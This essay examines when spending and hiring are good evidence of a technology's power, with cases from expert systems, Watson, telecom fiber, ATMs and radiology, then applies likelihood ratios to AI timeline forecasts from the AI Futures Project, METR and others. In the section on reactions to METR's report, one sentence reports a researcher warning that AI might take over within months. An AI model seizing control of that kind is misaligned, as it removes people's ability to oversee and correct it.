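Other companies saw Digital's success and bought expert systems too. Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig write in their textbook *Artificial Intelligence* that nearly every major American corporation had an AI group and that the industry grew from a few million dollars in 1980 to billions in 1988. Much of the industry then collapsed. Few companies had a task like Digital's, with definite right answers and tens of thousands of similar cases, enough to pay for constantly rewriting the rules. Since the buyers in 1986 were following Digital's example, their number added little evidence beyond Digital's own results.

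IBM's Watson became famous in 2011 for winning the quiz show *Jeopardy!*. The MD Anderson Cancer Center in Houston then hired IBM to build a system that would recommend cancer treatments. The first contract was for $2.4 million, but the center kept extending it until IBM's fees reached about $39 million. By the time the center put the project on hold in 2016, it had spent $62 million in total and had not used the system to treat patients outside of tests.

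These extensions were much weaker evidence than renewals usually are, because the staff had no finished product to judge and no simple way to score one, and much of the money came from donors. The project's failure is also weak evidence about Watson itself, because university auditors criticized how the center had managed and paid for the project but did not assess the science.

### One false number, many buyers

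The telecom boom of the late 1990s shows that spending can mislead even when companies have a lot to lose. Companies put enormous sums of their own and their lenders' money into fiber-optic cable, and several went bankrupt when it failed to pay off.

Much of the network building was based on a claim that internet traffic doubled every 100 days. The claim came from people at WorldCom, which owned one of the largest internet networks, and the US Department of Commerce repeated it in a 1998 report. Andrew Odlyzko, a mathematician at AT&T's research laboratory, and his colleague Kerry Coffman collected the traffic figures they could find and concluded that traffic had grown that fast briefly in 1995 and 1996, and had otherwise roughly doubled every year.

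Traffic that doubles every 100 days grows almost 13-fold in a year and about 25,000-fold in four years. Traffic that doubles once a year grows only 16-fold in four years, so a network built for the first forecast would be far too large under the second. In 2002 *The Wall Street Journal* reported that less than 3% of the installed fiber was in use.

If ten phone companies each lay cable because they believe WorldCom's statement that traffic doubles every 100 days, their spending is not further evidence for the statement, since they would have spent the same money even if it were false. An observer who reasons that so many companies would never risk so much money on a mistake is treating one piece of evidence, WorldCom's statement, as eleven.

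Each company could see its own traffic, which might have corrected the error, but one whose traffic only doubled each year could conclude that it was losing customers to WorldCom and build faster to win them back. Odlyzko's count was better evidence than all the construction because it didn't depend on what WorldCom had said. Likewise, when a cloud company orders chips because an AI developer has forecast demand, the order does not confirm the forecast.

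The fiber was still useful, because traffic kept growing and later internet companies got cheap capacity. The builders were right that people would want far more data, but they expected that demand to arrive several years sooner than it did, which was enough to ruin them.

### Tellers outlasted the cash machine

According to the financial software company MX, a 1973 *New York Times* article mentioned a forecast that cash machines would replace up to 75% of bank tellers. Between 1985 and 2002, the number of cash machines in the United States grew from 60,000 to 352,000, and the number of tellers grew from 500,000 to 527,000 (econlife, 2015).

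*Toil and Technology* (Bessen, 2015) explains why ATMs did little to reduce the total number of tellers in urban bank branches. The machines cut the number of tellers in an average urban branch from 20 to 13 between 1988 and 2004. That made branches cheaper to run, and banks opened 43% more of them in urban areas to compete for customers. The total number of urban tellers therefore fell by only about 7% (0.65 × 1.43 = 0.93), even though each branch needed 35% fewer. The remaining tellers spent more time selling loans and other services.

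The cash machine's effect was clear from the number of tellers per branch and from the banks' spending, since they bought almost 300,000 more machines in 17 years. The total number of teller jobs showed no such effect, so the banks' overall hiring was a misleading measure of the machine's power.

People then made the opposite mistake of taking the tellers' survival as proof that their jobs were safe. The number of tellers fell 44%, from about 608,000 in 2006 to 339,200 in 2025, and the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Tellers* projects a further 13% decline by 2035. The decline had already begun when Bessen wrote. FRED's *Employed full time* series, which leaves out part-time tellers, fell from a peak of 342,000 in 2007 to 264,000 by 2015.

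Schickling (2026), in *Vanguard Chief Economist*, attributes the fall in teller employment to mobile banking. Cash machines took over one of the things people did at a branch, while phones made the trip unnecessary. The share of customers who said they banked mainly at a branch fell from 36% in 2007 to 9% in 2025. Schickling thinks today's AI is closer to the cash machine than to mobile banking, and he may be right. But full-time teller employment peaked in 2007, the year the iPhone came out, so steady employment would not show when AI was about to become more like mobile banking.

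### Radiologists after Hinton's forecast

Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, told a Toronto audience in 2016 that people should stop training radiologists, the doctors who interpret medical scans. He thought it was obvious that AI would outperform them within five years, though he said it might take ten, a period that ended in 2026.

Hospitals did the opposite of what Hinton advised in 2016. In 2025 American training programs offered a record 1,208 places in radiology, and radiologists' average pay was about $520,000, 48% more than in 2015, Deena Mousa reported in *Works in Progress*. The Mayo Clinic had about 400 radiologists, 55% more than in 2016, according to *The New York Times*. Hinton told the newspaper that he had spoken too broadly in 2016 and had meant only the reading of images. He thought he had been wrong about the timing but not the direction.

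AI can read scans, even though hospitals still hire radiologists. Bessen wrote in 2015 that computers could already diagnose breast cancer from X-rays at least as well as the average radiologist. That was a narrow test, and programs that do well on one hospital's images often do worse on another's. Better evidence came in 2023 from a Swedish trial with 80,000 women, in which AI support reduced the work of reading mammograms by 44% and doctors found at least as many cancers as without it.

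A 2012 study of radiologists in Vancouver found that they spent 36% of their time reading images and the rest on things like talking to other doctors, supervising scans and teaching. If AI did all the reading instantly, a radiologist could handle about 1.56 times as many patients (1/0.64). The number of radiologists would then stay level if demand for their work grew by 56%. Medical rules also slow any job cuts, since hospitals, insurers and regulators generally want a doctor to be responsible for the diagnosis.

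For radiologists, high pay is an even less reliable sign than headcount. They take many years to train, so hospitals cannot quickly add more when the number of scans grows. A forecast like Hinton's could even raise pay for a while by discouraging students from entering a field where hospitals still need people.

### What the reliable cases have in common

Spending is most informative when buyers learn quickly whether a purchase worked, can measure the result, and bear the loss if it did not work. The table shows which of these conditions held in each case.

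| Case | What an observer saw | What the technology turned out to do | Quick feedback? | Measurable result? | Buyer bore the loss? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hybrid corn | Fast purchases where yields were high | Raised yields 15–20% | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| XCON at Digital | Growing use from 1980 | Saved $25–40 million a year | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Cash machines | 60,000 in 1985, 352,000 in 2002 | Cut tellers per urban branch by 35% | Yes | Yes | Yes |
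| Factory motors | Under 5% of drive power in 1900 | Helped transform factories in the 1920s | No | Partly | Yes |
| Dial switching | 60% of AT&T's network by 1940 | Replaced most operators | No | Yes | Yes |
| Computers | Heavy spending by 1987 | Raised productivity growth after 1995 | No | No | Yes |
| GM's robots | Tens of billions of dollars in the 1980s | Did little for GM, became standard later | No | Partly | Slowly |
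| Other expert systems | AI groups at most large companies | Mostly faded after 1988 | No | Rarely | Yes |
| Watson at MD Anderson | Repeated contract extensions | Never went into regular use | No | No | Partly |
| Telecom fiber | A construction boom | Mostly sat unused for years | No | Yes, but few checked | Yes |
| Teller jobs | 500,000 in 1985, 527,000 in 2002 | Cash machines took over much of the work | – | – | – |
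| Radiologist jobs | Record training places in 2025 | AI cut mammogram reading by 44% in a trial | – | – | – |

Spending was a good guide in the three cases where all the answers are yes. It can mislead even when buyers bear the loss themselves, as when fiber companies went bankrupt on a belief that nobody had tested. Quick feedback matters most, because it lets buyers correct a mistake before they have spent much on it and rely on their own evidence instead of someone else's claim.

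These cases are a poor sample for estimating how often spending misleads, because people remember spectacular failures and great surprises more than office equipment that did roughly what its buyers expected. They are better evidence of how spending misleads, since it overstated the power of some technologies and understated that of others.

When the three conditions hold, it is reasonable to believe that a product works if people keep buying it, but not that it doesn't work if people hold off on buying it. AT&T measured its switches carefully and paid for its own mistakes, yet it took 59 years to finish installing the switches.

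Employment needs a different check because the number of workers can rise while machines take over their work, as it did in both telephone exchanges and banks. The change there was visible only in measures such as calls per operator or tellers per branch, which a company leaves out when it publishes only its headcount.

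## How should a forecaster weigh hiring and spending?

The history of earlier technologies suggests which purchases to trust as evidence, but a forecaster also has to decide how far each piece of news should move her estimate. She can work this out with a likelihood ratio, which is how much more probable an observation is under one hypothesis than under another.

### When an AI company keeps hiring

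Suppose a forecaster thinks it equally likely that AI triples an AI company's software output or raises it by less than half. She then asks how probable each possible piece of news would be under each hypothesis. The probabilities here are illustrative, because nobody has measured them.

Say she puts the chance that the company keeps hiring engineers at 0.6 if AI triples output and 0.8 if AI adds less than half. When she reads that it did keep hiring, she updates with

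new odds = old odds × (probability under the first hypothesis ÷ probability under the second).

Her odds go from 1 to 0.75, which is a probability of 43% (0.75/1.75). The news has moved her by seven percentage points.

Now suppose that the company stops hiring engineers while its output keeps growing. She gives this a chance of 0.2 if AI triples output and 0.03 if it adds less than half. Her odds go to 6.7, a probability of 87%. The company could also stop hiring and see its output stall:

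| What the company does | Chance if AI triples output | Chance if AI adds less than half | New probability that AI triples output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keeps hiring engineers | 0.6 | 0.8 | 43% |
| Stops hiring them, and output keeps growing | 0.2 | 0.03 | 87% |
| Stops hiring them, and output stalls | 0.2 | 0.17 | 54% |

Hiring barely changes her estimate because a growing company has many reasons to hire whether or not its AI is good. Very few things let a company produce more without hiring, so that news changes her estimate a lot, but she expects to see it only about one time in nine. Her three new probabilities, weighted by how often she expects each outcome, average exactly 50%. They have to, because otherwise she could have changed her estimate before hearing any news.

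Continued hiring should lower a forecaster's probability that AI triples engineers' output from 50% to 10% only if such hiring is nine times less likely when AI triples output than when it doesn't, for example 0.1 against 0.9. That ratio is hard to defend when customers buy much more software as it gets cheaper, because tripled output can then raise the number of engineers a company wants.

The 87% depends heavily on the 0.03. Overstaffed companies can also stop hiring and keep growing, as Block may have done. If she raises the 0.03 to 0.1, the same news raises her estimate only to 67%. Before updating much, she should check whether the company was overstaffed and whether its output is hard to inflate.

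### Ten companies may be one observation

If ten AI companies all keep hiring and each decides independently, the ratio of 0.75 applies ten times and lowers her estimate from 50% to about 5%. If nine of them follow the first, the ratio applies once, and her estimate should stay at 43%.

Real companies are somewhere in between. Suppose one company stops hiring engineers while its output grows, and a second then does the same. If the decisions were independent, the second would have a ratio of 6.7, like the first, and would move her from 87% to 98%. But if investors press every company to match the leader, she might put the chance that the second follows at 0.7 if AI triples output and 0.5 if it doesn't. The ratio is then only 1.4, and the second decision moves her from 87% to 90%.

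AI companies have plenty of reasons to change their hiring and spending at the same time, since they recruit from the same small group of people and many depend on the same investors. So a forecaster learns more from a company that goes against the others.

### A milestone defined by a staffing choice

Some forecasters predict a staffing decision directly. The AI Futures Project, which published the scenario *AI 2027* in April 2025, forecasts when an AI will be so good at coding that the leading AI company, if forced to choose, would keep the AI and lose its software engineers. The group calls this AI the Automated Coder.

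The definition covers everything that matters to the company, including review and reliability, without anyone having to choose a benchmark score. But a company is unlikely to have to choose between engineers and AI, because it can have both. Suppose a company's engineers could produce 100 units of software a year without AI, its AI could produce 120 without engineers, and together they produce 400. The AI has reached the milestone, since the company would rather lose the engineers than the AI. But firing the engineers would cut output by 280 units, so the company would probably keep them and might well hire more. The Automated Coder could therefore arrive without any layoffs.

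The forecasters also define a later milestone, the Superhuman AI Researcher, by a staffing choice. A company that reached it would rather rely entirely on AI researchers than have a team of the world's best human researchers with no AI.

### How the dates moved

AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (December 2025) estimated when the Automated Coder would arrive by extrapolating METR's time horizons. It adjusted the trend because AI would speed up its own development, growth in computing power and staff might slow, and later doublings of the horizon might get easier. The forecasters then guessed which horizon would be long enough to replace a coding staff. Their new dates for full coding automation were about three to five years later than in their *AI 2027* model, mostly because they modeled AI's effect on research differently and only partly because of new evidence.

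The dates then moved earlier:

| Update | Main evidence | Daniel Kokotajlo's median | Eli Lifland's median |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | Time horizons | Late 2029 | 2032 |
| April 2026 | Newer time horizons | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 |
| August 2026 | Uplift, revenue and time horizons | November 2027 | January 2030 |
| November 2026 | METR's study of Anthropic | 2027, for the later milestone | 2027, for the later milestone |

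In the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (April 2026), both forecasters shortened their estimates of how long the time horizon takes to double, from 5.5 months to between 4 and 4.5. Kokotajlo also cut the time horizon he thought an Automated Coder would need, at an 80% success rate, from three years to one, because a new Claude model had impressed him. That change reflects his judgment about what the horizon means for staffing, which nobody can yet check.

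In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) conceded that it is unclear which horizon would be enough, or whether any finite horizon would be. They added two methods, one based on uplift and one on revenue.

The uplift method assumes that the gain from AI, meaning uplift minus one, doubles at a steady rate. If uplift is u today, has to reach U, and the gain doubles every d months, the wait in months is

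d × log₂((U − 1) / (u − 1)).

Kokotajlo's figures were an uplift of 2 today, a doubling time of five months and a required uplift of 20. The gain has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes about 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, and the milestone arrives in May 2028. (The full model also has automation speeding up research.)

This method's result doesn't depend very heavily on today's uplift. An uplift of 1.2 gives a wait of 33 months, and an uplift of 4 gives a wait of 13 months. The doubling time matters more. If it were ten months instead of five, the date would move to early 2030.

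Self-reports are more useful here than usual, because if Anthropic's staff always report three times their true gain, their answers still give the right doubling time. But the forecasters compared a 2025 survey of heavy Claude Code users with a different survey in 2026. The reported gain rose from 0.25 to 3 in seven months, and some of that rise may come from the change in who answered.

One commenter objected that a speedup, however large, doesn't show that AI can work without engineers. If people must still do 5% of the coding, the speedup could be 20x, but a company that fired them would finish nothing. The AI Futures Project avoids this problem by assuming that AI eventually learns to do every coding task.

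### Linking revenue to automation

In December 2025 the AI Futures Project gave revenue some weight but did not build it into its model. AI developers were earning about $20 billion a year. If that revenue grew 4.1-fold a year, it would reach $100 trillion, most of the world economy, around the end of 2031. The forecasters noted that every earlier fast-growing technology industry had leveled off, and that nobody knew what revenue would correspond to general AI.

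By August they had linked revenue to capability instead of to the calendar. They used the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores on many benchmarks, and found that the leading AI company's revenue had grown tenfold for every 15 points. If the index is E₀ and revenue is R₀ today, revenue at index E is

R = R₀ × 10^((E − E₀)/15).

The index was rising 15 points a year. If slower data center construction cut that to 10 points, revenue would grow 4.6-fold a year instead of tenfold, so the forecast accounts for a slowdown in capability. The forecasters then guess how much revenue the leading company would have when the Automated Coder arrives, and find the date when revenue would reach that level. They expected revenue to grow more slowly than it had in the past, with medians of five- to sevenfold a year.

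The weak point is the assumption that revenue follows capability. Lifland and colleagues pointed out that revenue also depends on profit margins and on how much computing a company uses to serve customers. In the autumn, OpenAI's revenue stayed flat for two months even though the company had released a stronger model.

All three methods gave similar dates, which made Kokotajlo somewhat more confident. But each forecaster chose the inputs to all three methods himself, and the group acknowledged that it might have unconsciously picked figures that fit its existing views. So the agreement should count for less than agreement among three forecasters who had never spoken to each other.

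### One report moves everyone

In November, METR's finding that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before changed these forecasts more than any other evidence did. Lorica reports that METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the speedup, and that it tentatively estimated that AI accounted for about 80% of the current acceleration.

Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, calculated that AI was progressing about 1.7 times as fast as its historical pace. Three months earlier, even the most aggressive version of the model, Kokotajlo's, had given less than a 4% chance of a speedup that large by November.

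They then kept only the simulated futures that matched METR's estimate. In those futures, the median date for the Superhuman AI Researcher was February 2027. Simpler extrapolations gave dates from July 2027 to mid-2028. The forecasters concluded that this AI would probably arrive in 2027 unless someone deliberately slowed development. In August, Kokotajlo had given it a 50% chance of arriving before 2029.

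Keeping only the matching futures treats METR's estimate as correct, which is a strong assumption. Suppose a forecaster starts at 4% and thinks METR would report a result like this with probability 0.7 if the speedup is real and 0.1 if it isn't. The ratio of 7 raises her forecast to about 23%. She could reasonably go higher if she already distrusted the model behind the 4%, and Lifland and colleagues think their model went wrong somewhere. But METR's estimate falls to 1.4 times the earlier pace when the analysis includes other companies' models, and according to METR, much of the evidence Anthropic redacted had several plausible interpretations.

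*Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026) collected reactions to METR's report. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel now expected superintelligence by 2030, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano warned that AI might take over within 6 to 12 months, and many others remained skeptical. Someone who counts each shorter timeline as separate evidence is probably counting the same report several times.

### METR's simpler model

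METR published Thomas Kwa's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* in February 2026. Kwa thought the AI Futures Model was very complex, with 33 parameters where his model has eight, and too sensitive to time horizons. One of that model's parameters, which sets whether later doublings get easier, could move the forecast date for the Automated Coder from 2028 to 2049.

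Kwa's model has no time horizons. It assumes that AI automates a share f of research tasks, so that the company's L human researchers concentrate on the rest. Research output is proportional to

(L / (1 − f))^α × C^ζ,

where C is computing power, and α and ζ determine how much extra labor and extra computing help. Suppose α is 0.2, a value within Kwa's range. Doubling the number of researchers raises research output by only 15%, while raising f from 50% to 99% multiplies it by 2.2.

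The automated share follows an S-shaped curve as effective compute grows. Effective compute is computing power multiplied by how efficiently software uses it. With a typical value for the speed of automation, effective compute has to grow about 20-fold to raise the share from 50% to 73%. Further 20-fold increases raise it to 88%, 95%, 98% and 99%. At the model's starting rates, effective compute grows 13-fold a year, so each step takes about 14 months. The median date for 99% automation is 2032.

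Kwa deliberately made assumptions that push the date later. In his model, AI never automates everything, and no amount of work on one task makes up for leaving another undone. If both assumptions held exactly, firing all the researchers would stop the work, so a company would never prefer to do it and the staffing milestone would never arrive. Yet in most of the simulations, research output is 300 to 3,000 times higher by 2035. A forecaster who waited for companies to prefer AI to their staff could miss that increase.

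The model also treats hiring as a cause of AI progress. It assumes that human research labor doubles every year until 2029, so an AI company that keeps hiring reaches automation slightly sooner.

### From revenue growth to a date for general AI

In 2026, Thomas Larsen, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, made a simpler argument from revenue. Anthropic's revenue had grown about tenfold a year for three years, reaching $10 billion at the end of 2025. He thought the leading AI company would have revenue between $100 billion and $10 trillion a year when artificial general intelligence (AGI) arrives. If that company had $10 trillion, about a tenth of the world economy, the whole AI industry would probably account for at least half of the economy, which is hard to imagine without AGI. If Anthropic's revenue kept growing tenfold a year, it would reach $100 billion at the end of 2026 and $10 trillion at the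 end of 2028, so AGI would arrive between those dates.

Larsen defined AGI as the point where removing the AIs would slow AI research more than removing the people, which is close to the staffing choice that defines the Automated Coder. He was less sure that the revenue growth would continue, and the dates depend heavily on it. If revenue only tripled each year, the same thresholds would give a range from early 2028 to spring 2032.

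A critic called the argument circular. If a company can earn $10 trillion only by building AGI, then predicting that revenue already assumes AGI. The critic compared the prediction to expecting a giant dog because a puppy has doubled in size in a few weeks.

Defenders replied that the growth so far is a fact, whatever one believes about AGI. We know from other puppies that a puppy will stop growing, whereas AI could in principle do most of the work in the economy. A critic therefore needs a reason to expect growth to slow. One such reason is that Anthropic had grown partly by giving customers a larger share of its computing power, which it cannot keep doing forever.

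Both sides have a point, because Anthropic's past revenue is evidence but its projected revenue is not. Suppose a forecaster thinks there is a 20% chance of AGI by the end of 2028, and that three years of tenfold growth were 2.5 times as likely if AGI is that close as if it is not. That growth raises her estimate to 38%. The $10 trillion that Anthropic might earn doesn't raise it further, since it is part of what she is trying to predict.

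Growth in the industry's total revenue can also mislead. Todd (2026), in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, found that AI companies' combined revenue grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at a rate of eightfold a year in early 2026. Much of this acceleration could happen without any company's growth speeding up. If one company has revenue of 20 and grows 3.5-fold a year, and another has 10 and grows tenfold, the total grows 5.7-fold in the first year and 7.3-fold in the second, because the faster-growing company makes up more of the total.

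All of these trends must eventually end. Heninger and Kidd (2025), in *Trends in Economic Inputs to AI*, extended the growth in staff numbers and found that OpenAI would have 210,000 employees in 2030 and 32 billion in 2047. If Anthropic's funding kept growing on trend, it would exceed the world's total wealth by 2033. The extrapolations are useful only until something forces growth to slow, and a forecaster has to judge whether AGI would come before then.

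### Can AI researchers make up for a shortage of chips?

How fast AI progresses once it can do researchers' work depends on whether extra researchers can replace extra computing. If every idea needs a large experiment, a million AI researchers would spend most of their time waiting for chips. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to answer this using data on AI companies' hiring and spending.

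They collected headcounts, wages and computing costs for OpenAI, Anthropic, DeepMind and DeepSeek, 27 company-years in all, between 2014 and 2024. A company that wants to do research as cheaply as possible will choose its mix of computing and staff so that

ln(K/H) = σ × ln(w/r) + constant,

where K is research computing, H is headcount, w is the wage and r is the price of computing. The elasticity of substitution, σ, is the percentage by which computing per employee rises when staff become 1% more expensive relative to computing. Above 1, the two replace each other easily. Below 1, a shortage of either holds back research.

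The first version gave a σ of 2.58, which suggested that researchers and chips were good substitutes. The second accounted for the growing size of the best AI models and gave −0.10. A negative σ is impossible in the economic model, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and a σ of zero would mean that researchers cannot replace experiments at all.

The same records can support opposite conclusions. Suppose computing becomes ten times cheaper relative to wages, and companies respond by using 380 times as much of it per employee. Companies then look very willing to substitute computing for labor, with a σ of 2.58. But suppose the largest models also need 380 times as much computing to train. Each employee can then run only as many full-scale experiments as before, and each experiment costs 38 times as much relative to a salary. If companies kept buying the same number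 of experiments per employee at that price, they apparently could not replace them with labor.

Neither estimate is reliable. Whitfill and Wu had no data on research computing, so they assumed it was always a third of training computing, based on a news report about OpenAI in 2024. This assumption keeps the number of full-scale experiments constant, and they warn that it could make the second estimate badly wrong. The first estimate falls to 0.89, just below 1, when they measure the price of computing differently. Their headcounts also include sales and office staff. Heninger and Kidd found that two kinds of source for OpenAI's headcount differed by about a factor of two.

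METR's finding about Anthropic is some evidence against a σ near zero. If researchers could not replace computing at all, AI assistance could hardly have sped up progress beyond what extra computing explains. The forecasting models use intermediate values, with Kwa setting σ to exactly 1 and the AI Futures Model's median working out to about 0.87.

### Which signs should move a forecast most?

The table ranks six kinds of evidence by how much each would move a forecaster who starts out 50% confident that AI triples software output. The ratios are rough judgments and apply to news that points toward powerful AI.

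| Evidence | Likelihood ratio | Moves 50% to | How long after AI becomes capable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hiring falls behind output | 6.7 | 87% | A year or more |
| AI spending approaches what staff earn | 3 | 75% | A few months |
| Most customers renew and expand | 2 | 67% | Three months to a year |
| Revenue grows quickly | 1.5 | 60% | A few months |
| Job postings fall | 1.2 | 55% | Varies, and can come first |
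| Companies announce AI layoffs | 1.1 | 52% | Varies, and can come first |

Hiring relative to output deserves the most weight because growing demand cannot explain a change in it. It changes slowly, though, because companies shrink mainly by not replacing people who leave. Output is also hard to measure well. Kwa (2026) started from Anthropic's report that its staff were merging eight times as much code per day and concluded that AI coding agents had more than doubled researchers' output. In one standard formula, if coding contributes a third of research output, eight times the code gives twice the research (8^(1/3) = 2). Kwa assumed that each line was as good as before, and some of his METR colleagues disagree with his conclusion.

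AI spending relative to pay ranks second because a company that spends as much on an engineer's AI as on the engineer must expect a large gain. This spending shows up within months, but mandates and investors' money can inflate it. Renewals rule out curiosity as the reason for buying, but few public records separate them from first purchases. Revenue figures appear quickly and cover the whole market, but they reflect prices as well as capability, and most of the revenue comes from a few companies.

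Job postings and announced layoffs can come before AI can do the work, because managers act on forecasts. They are an early sign of what managers believe, but poor evidence of what AI can do.

An indicator that changes slowly can also be badly out of date. Headcounts that reflect last year's models could look reassuring just as the newest models become able to do most of the job.

### Where benchmarks lead

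Benchmarks usually move first, because researchers can test a model within days of its release. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) estimated in February that progress on measurable trends was running at about 65% of the pace in their scenario. Second Thoughts, an AI blog, pointed out that this figure mostly reflected benchmark scores and data center construction. Uplift was at 17% of the predicted level and revenue at 80%.

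By November, after METR's report, the forecasters put AI's effect on the pace of progress five months ahead of the scenario. The two comparisons measure somewhat different things, and the second depends on one study. But if both are roughly right, the practical effect of AI went from far behind the benchmarks to ahead of schedule in nine months. One would expect this if people remain a bottleneck until AI can do nearly all the steps.

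Forecasters who discounted fast progress have done badly lately. *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) compares predictions with what happened in the 18 months to October 2026. Superforecasters, who have the best records on world events, underestimated AI progress the most, and AI experts underestimated it too. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic, but a reader who took their "six months" to mean six to 18 months would have done well. Leaders can make such statements without committing to anything, yet their forecasts were better than the skeptics' during this period. This is only one period, though, and because AI progressed quickly in it, anyone who predicted fast progress would have looked accurate.

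Benchmarks give earlier evidence than hiring and spending only for work that a program or a panel can score. A model could become good at other work, such as negotiating with suppliers, without any score changing. The first public sign of that improvement might be that a company renews and expands its AI contract, then handles more business with the same number of people.
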